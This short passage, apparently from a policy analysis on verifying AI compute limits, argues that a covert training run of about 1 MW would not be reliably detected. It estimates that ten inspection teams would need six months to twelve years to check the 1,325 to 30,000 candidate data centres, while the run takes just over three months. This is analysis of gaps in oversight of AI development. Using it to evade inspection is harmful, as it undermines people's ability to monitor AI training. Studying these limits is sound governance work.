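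None of these combinations reliably detects the smaller run. Without a tip, inspectors would have to visit every plausible site of about 1 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten's figures imply that there are 1,325 to 30,000 data centres of at least that size, not counting other kinds of buildings. Ten teams, each inspecting one site per working day, would need six months to twelve years to visit them all, but the run would take just over three months.
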